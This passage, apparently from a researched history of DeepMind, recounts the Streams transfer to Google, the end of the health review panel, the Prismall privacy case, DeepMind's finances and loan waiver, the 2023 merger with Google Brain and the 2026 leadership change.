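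In *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) gave scale as the main reason for the move. They wanted to turn Streams into an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere, and said that Google's experience with products for billions of users was one reason they had sold DeepMind to it. They also cited the arrival at Google of David Feinberg, an American hospital executive. DeepMind added that it would explore any products that came from its medical research with Google, so later products might well follow Streams out of DeepMind.

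Critics thought DeepMind had broken its word. According to Silicon UK, Suleyman had promised in 2016 never to link patients' data to Google's accounts, products or services. Now Streams was to become a Google product. Julia Powles, a researcher at New York University, called the move "trust demolition". The privacy group medConfidential recalled DeepMind's earlier assurances that it would not share Streams data with Google.

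DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data and would make every decision about its use, subject to their contracts and data protection law. That was a real protection, because a data processor may not decide on its own to use records for purposes such as advertising. But the reply did not answer the critics, because Suleyman's promise had concerned Google's involvement, not the hospitals' rights. Powles told *The Guardian* that it was "sleight of hand" to say that Google would process the data without associating it with Google's products.

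The panel had anticipated this difficulty in its 2018 report. It noted that DeepMind Health's website promised never to connect data to Google accounts or services, while the breast cancer project planned to use Google's cloud storage. The panel did not think this endangered patients, but asked DeepMind to explain in plain language what "connected" meant. Without a definition, the promise could mean anything from a ban on targeted advertising to complete separation from Google, and only the narrower reading was compatible with the transfer.

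The move took ten months to complete. Google said it wanted the full consent of its partners, who could choose whether to continue. According to Li, in *DeepMind health team officially joins Google Health*, Google confirmed on 18 September 2019 that the Royal Free, Imperial College Healthcare, and Taunton and Somerset trusts would move with the Streams app. Yeovil District Hospital, which had also signed a contract for the app, was not among them. According to its website, the Royal Free was nearly three years into a five-year partnership with "the British technology company DeepMind".

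### Why the panel ended

The Verge Today (2018) reports that when DeepMind announced the transfer, it said the panel had been a governance structure for a British entity and was unlikely to suit a global effort. This was a weak reason for ending the panel. The panel had written that its principles should apply worldwide, and the hospitals using Streams were still British. Google could have added foreign members or kept the panel for its NHS work.

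In April 2019, the Wall Street Journal explained more fully why Google had ended the DeepMind Health review panel. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, panel members had questioned how much information they were getting, how much force their recommendations had, and whether DeepMind could remain independent of Google. Google had discussed restructuring the panel but decided to end it, and the members planned a final report on the lessons learned. Techzine, summarising the Journal's story, says these disagreements contributed to the decision.

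The complaint about information is a little surprising, because the panel praised DeepMind's openness in both annual reports. Relations may have worsened after the transfer was announced, or members may have been more polite in print. By contrast, the panel had already made the complaint about independence publicly in 2018.

Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Page, reportedly distrusted outside oversight because he thought outsiders serve their own ends. Two guests at the ethics board's meeting at SpaceX later backed a competitor, which gave him some grounds for this view. The health panel is a poor example of such self-interest, since its members published their interests, worked unpaid for two years, and mostly asked DeepMind to explain itself better.

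Google cancelled its external AI council that same month, after little more than a week. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) reports that the council's eight members were to meet four times in 2019 to discuss questions such as military uses of AI and biased algorithms. Employees had objected above all to Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigration. The council ended before it met because of Google's choice of members, whereas the health panel had worked for three years and ended when the business it scrutinised moved into Google.

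### The end of Streams and the patients' claim

DeepMind had given up its panel and its control of Streams so that the app could become the worldwide assistant described in the 2018 announcement, but that expansion never happened. In August 2021 Google broke up its health division, and Feinberg left to run Cerner, a medical records company. Days later, news broke that Google was shutting Streams down. Olsen wrote in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* that nearly all the NHS trusts had reportedly stopped using it by then.

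The dispute over the Royal Free's records lasted longer. Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million people. He used a representative action, in which one person sues for everyone with the same interest. He did not have to recruit the others, but the claim had to succeed even for the person with the weakest case.

In May 2023 the High Court dismissed the claim before trial in *Prismall -v- Google UK* (2023). The judge considered a hypothetical patient who had visited hospital once, about nothing sensitive, and whom the transfer had not upset. The record might not even mention the patient's medical condition. The patient might also have written about the visit on social media, and so could not reasonably expect it to stay private. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in December 2024 in *Prismall -v- Google UK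 Limited and another* (2024).

The appeal judges accepted that patients can normally expect identifiable information in their medical notes to stay private. They held only that this was not true in every case, which was enough to defeat a claim on behalf of all the patients. No court has therefore decided whether Google and DeepMind misused the records of a patient with a stronger case, such as someone who had told nobody about a stigmatised illness.

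### Suleyman's leave and exit

Suleyman was on leave when the health team completed its move. When his leave began in August 2019, DeepMind said he was taking time out after ten hectic years. The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had complained that he bullied them, and that DeepMind had hired an outside lawyer to investigate. DeepMind took away most of his management duties.

In December 2019 Suleyman announced that he was joining Google, where he became a vice president working on AI policy, reportedly with no staff. In a joint statement in 2021, the two companies confirmed the investigation and said that he had undertaken professional training and was not managing large teams. Neither has published the lawyer's findings, so outsiders cannot judge whether the outcome was fair to him or to those who complained. The new job kept him away from the staff he had managed but gave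 him a senior title at the parent company and, by 2021, a seat on the Google council that was to review DeepMind's work.

Suleyman responded to the complaints in 2021, saying he accepted feedback that he "drove people too hard" and that his management had at times not been constructive. He apologised unequivocally to those affected. He left Google in January 2022 for Greylock, the venture capital firm where Reid Hoffman was a partner. In an interview with Hoffman that month, he apologised again, saying he had been demanding and relentless and had expected too much of people.

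## Losses, Alphabet's funding and the 2023 merger

Alphabet funded DeepMind throughout the talks over independence and the transfer of the health business. DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company that Google bought, files audited annual accounts at Companies House, the UK's register of companies.

### The accounts

The table starts in 2015, the first full year under Google's ownership. All amounts are in millions of pounds.

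| Year | Turnover | Staff costs | Profit or loss after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 44.2 | −34 |
| 2016 | 40.3 | 104.7 | −94 |
| 2017 | 54.4 | 200 | −302.2 |
| 2018 | 102.8 | 398 | −470.2 |
| 2019 | 265.5 | 468 | −476.6 |
| 2020 | 826.2 | – | 43.8 |
| 2021 | 1,364.7 | 969.4 | 102.4 |
| 2022 | 1,080.7 | 594.5 | 60.9 |
| 2023 | 1,526.9 | 826.2 | 112.9 |

The figures from 2021 onwards come from the accounts, and the earlier ones come from press reports, which do not always agree. For 2016, Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* gives a loss of £123.5m, Business Insider India's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* (2018) gives £126.6m, and City A.M.'s *Google’s DeepMind tripled its multimillion pound spending on artificial intelligence tech talent* gives £94m. These are probably the same loss measured before interest,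 before tax, and after a tax credit of about £32m, respectively. The table uses City A.M.'s figures for 2015 and 2016 on that assumption.

DeepMind spent most of the money on staff. It had about 700 employees in 2017 and about 1,000 when it published its 2019 accounts, so staff costs per head rose from roughly £290,000 to nearly £470,000. These figures overstate pay because they also include items such as travel. But leading researchers could earn more than $1m a year, according to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*. Google had to keep paying the market rate to retain them.

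In 2019, the year of its largest loss, DeepMind took in £265.5m, all of it from other companies in the group. It spent £717m on administrative expenses, which cover nearly all of a research laboratory's costs, leaving an operating loss of about £451m. The loss before tax was £460.9m, according to City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses*. The difference of roughly £9m was most likely interest on DeepMind's debts to the group. A tax charge of £15.7m brought the loss after tax to £476.6m. Companies can record a tax charge even when they lose money, for example if they write down tax credits they no longer expect to use.

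### The loan that Google waived

Alphabet covered much of the shortfall by lending DeepMind money. At the end of 2018 DeepMind had £1.04bn of debt due within a year, including £883m owed to Alphabet, according to City A.M.'s *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* also reported the debt. DeepMind could not have repaid it from a turnover of £102.8m, but Alphabet owned the company and had little reason to bankrupt it.

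In 2019 Google Ireland Holdings, another Alphabet subsidiary, waived repayment of a £1.1bn loan to DeepMind and the interest on it, as Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* reported. The exact sum was probably £1,114.8m, which DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) lists as a capital contribution. That is £232m more than DeepMind owed Alphabet at the end of 2018, so it had presumably kept borrowing.

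The waiver did not reduce the loss for 2019. DeepMind explained in its 2022 accounts that it adds any debt waived by a parent company directly to its equity, the value of the owner's stake, and does not count it as income. The waiver turned a loan that Alphabet could call in into an investment that it could not. This cost the group nothing, because a debt between two subsidiaries cancels out in Alphabet's own accounts.

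In 2023 DeepMind paid Alphabet a dividend of £175m. At the start of that year its profit and loss account still showed a deficit of £670.6m, and British companies can normally pay dividends only out of accumulated profits. The waived loan probably counted towards the amount DeepMind could distribute.

Nobody has reported a link between the waiver and the talks over independence, which were still going on in some form. In principle the waiver made a spin-out easier, because an independent DeepMind would otherwise have had to repay the loan or negotiate relief from it. But it gave DeepMind no money for the following year.

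### A profit set inside the group

DeepMind made its first profit, £43.8m, in 2020, after its turnover had tripled in a year. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* noted that DeepMind gave no specific reason for the jump and mentioned a suspicion of creative accounting. Later filings suggest that the profit simply reflected how DeepMind charges other Alphabet companies for research and development. In its accounts for 2022, DeepMind stated that it calculates the fee by adding a margin to its expenses, which makes a profit almost automatic.

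DeepMind probably adopted this arrangement, or something close to it, in 2020. Before that, its revenue had come mostly from specific projects for Google, such as cooling data centres and improving the Google Assistant, and loans had paid for much of its other research. After the change, fees from the group covered all of DeepMind's costs.

The effect is clearest in 2022, when DeepMind's turnover fell by £284m, about a fifth, but it still made a profit of £61m because its expenses had fallen by £244m. In 2024 its turnover fell again, to £1,325m, while its profit rose to £174m, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for that year. Operating profit was 7% of expenses in 2022, 10% in 2023 and about 19% in 2024, so the margin changed as well as the costs.

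DeepMind's losses and profits are therefore a poor measure of what it was worth. If Google had paid £750m for the work of 2019 instead of £265.5m, DeepMind would have reported an operating profit of £33m with the same staff and the same research. Tax rules require related companies to charge each other roughly what strangers would pay, so Alphabet could not set the price freely, but DeepMind had no outside customers to provide a comparison. Its accounts also left out the value of most of its discoveries. For instance, it gave away AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures, and a saving on Google's electricity bill would appear in Google's results.

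The filings are more informative about control. In its report for 2023, DeepMind stated that other Alphabet companies directly employed its workforce, so its staff costs were charges from the group. Its two directors that year, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, were not founders. Hassabis ran the laboratory but was not on the company's board.

The company also had no public guarantee of long-term funding. When it published its 2019 accounts, its parent had agreed to support it for at least another year, and Google LLC gave similar twelve-month assurances in later years. Parent companies often give such assurances so that auditors can treat a subsidiary as able to pay its bills, so they don't necessarily signal distrust. But they were much shorter than the commitment in the abandoned term sheet, which covered ten years and $15bn.

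Google would have risked losing the researchers if it had cut DeepMind's funding, but it could wait, whereas DeepMind needed new money every year. DeepMind's rising costs also made the founders' plan to leave less credible. The $5bn they hoped to raise would have covered more than five years of spending at the 2019 level, but less than three at the 2021 level. A new laboratory could have started smaller, but it would have had to outbid Google for the same people.

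### The merger with Google Brain

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red" (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). The threat was embarrassing because ChatGPT relied on the transformer, a neural network design that Google's own researchers had published in 2017. Google had two large AI laboratories, DeepMind in London and Google Brain in California, which competed for computing power and sometimes duplicated each other's work.

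Alphabet had begun to integrate DeepMind more closely with the rest of the group before it announced the merger. Until the end of 2022, it reported DeepMind's results under "Other Bets", the category for businesses outside Google. From January 2023, it reported them under corporate costs, saying that DeepMind's work served the whole group.

On 20 April 2023 Pichai announced that the two laboratories would become one unit, Google DeepMind. He argued that a single team backed by Google's computing power would progress faster and build more capable systems more safely. In his own announcement, Hassabis also emphasised speed, closer collaboration and simpler decisions. Both presented the merger as a step towards AGI, but the timing suggests that competition with OpenAI mattered at least as much.

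Hassabis became chief executive of Google DeepMind and reported to Pichai. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became Google's chief scientist and also reported to Pichai. He was to advise both Google DeepMind and Google Research, the part of his old organisation that stayed outside the merger. James Manyika, a senior executive, took over Google Research. Dean's first task was to help lead the development of a series of models that could handle images as well as text, which became Gemini. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's head of research, took charge of a new scientific board that oversaw Google DeepMind's research.

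Dean took the title of chief scientist, which Legg had held at DeepMind. Legg became chief AGI scientist, with a focus on how to recognise AGI and make it safe. Suleyman had already left Google, so two of DeepMind's three founders remained.

DeepMind told Companies House that the merger, which it called an "internal alignment of priorities", had "no impact on the operations of the company". This was legally accurate, even though the merger was the largest reorganisation in DeepMind's history. The company kept the same owner and continued to sell research to the group. Pichai needed no outsider's consent to merge the laboratories, and no public document gave DeepMind's founders or an ethics board the power to stop him.

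### The review bodies after the merger

Google DeepMind had an internal Responsibility and Safety Council, which checked research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. Its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the executive in charge of responsibility. Google DeepMind has since described an AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, which deals with extreme risks from future systems and works with the other council. The members of both councils work for Google DeepMind and answer to its management.

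The Verge reported that Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, which was to oversee DeepMind's work from 2021, was the company's "highest review board". A dispute that went beyond Google DeepMind would therefore have gone mostly to executives who, like Hassabis, worked for Pichai.

These bodies may have done more useful work than the original ethics board. They had current projects to examine, and reviewers who know the research can find problems that outsiders would miss. But none is known to have had independent members or the power to overrule Google's management. Legg's council dealt with the danger that had led the founders to ask for an ethics board in 2013, but it had none of the legal authority over AGI that the board reportedly had.

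### What Hassabis gained and DeepMind lost

The merger greatly increased Hassabis's power within Google. Brain's researchers now worked for him, while Dean, who had helped found Brain, had a grander title but no longer managed it. Hassabis also gained more influence over Google's computing power and the models behind its products. These changes are strong evidence that the merger was not meant to push him aside.

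But he held this power as Pichai's subordinate, and the merger created none of the binding rules the founders had sought. It also reduced the operational autonomy that DeepMind had said it enjoyed in 2021. Gemini had to serve Google's products and keep pace with OpenAI, so the London laboratory had less freedom to set its own priorities.

DeepMind had not been legally independent since 2014, but its practical separation had partly made up for this. The merger ended much of that separation. Hassabis accepted a larger role in exchange, which fits his later view that taking part in decisions matters more than formal governance. The weakness of the bargain was that Pichai could change the role.

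### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chairman. He also became Alphabet's chief scientist, Axios reports, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. In his memo Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for "the big picture". Kavukcuoglu, by then chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the unit.

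Dean left the same day after 27 years at Google. He and three well-known colleagues founded Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, which is an American type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Google is an investor and supplies its computing power. Dean told *The New York Times* that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. DeepMind's founders had wanted similar freedom with Google's funding, but they had tried to take an existing laboratory with them. Dean took only a few people, which was much easier for Google to accept.

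Three anonymous DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. They thought the laboratory was losing some of its independence without its own chief executive. One called the change a "small step" in a gradual trend, and another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Several prominent London researchers had also recently left for Anthropic, including John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold.

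Google denied that power was moving to California. A spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that the unit would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. This addresses the fear that Google might scale back the London office, but it does less to address the engineers' point about authority, because the person in charge of daily operations now works at headquarters and reports directly to Pichai. But Hassabis had also reported to Pichai, so the formal chain of command is no shorter, and Kavukcuoglu is a DeepMind veteran rather than an executive brought in from Google.

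Pichai also had a commercial reason to act. Google had missed several deadlines for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model, and engineers blamed this on a failure to prioritize coding. One said he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office, whereas Sergey Brin was closely involved. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. By December 2026 Google had released Gemini 4, one of the strongest public models. The release is weak evidence that the new structure worked, because Google said it had begun training the model before the change.

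Staff in London have tried to gain some power. In May 2026, after Google's agreement with the Pentagon, a group of them began a campaign for union recognition. Nolan calls this the first formal attempt of its kind at a leading AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service. By August the two sides were arguing over which employees the union would represent, and some staff feared that managers in California would take a harder line.
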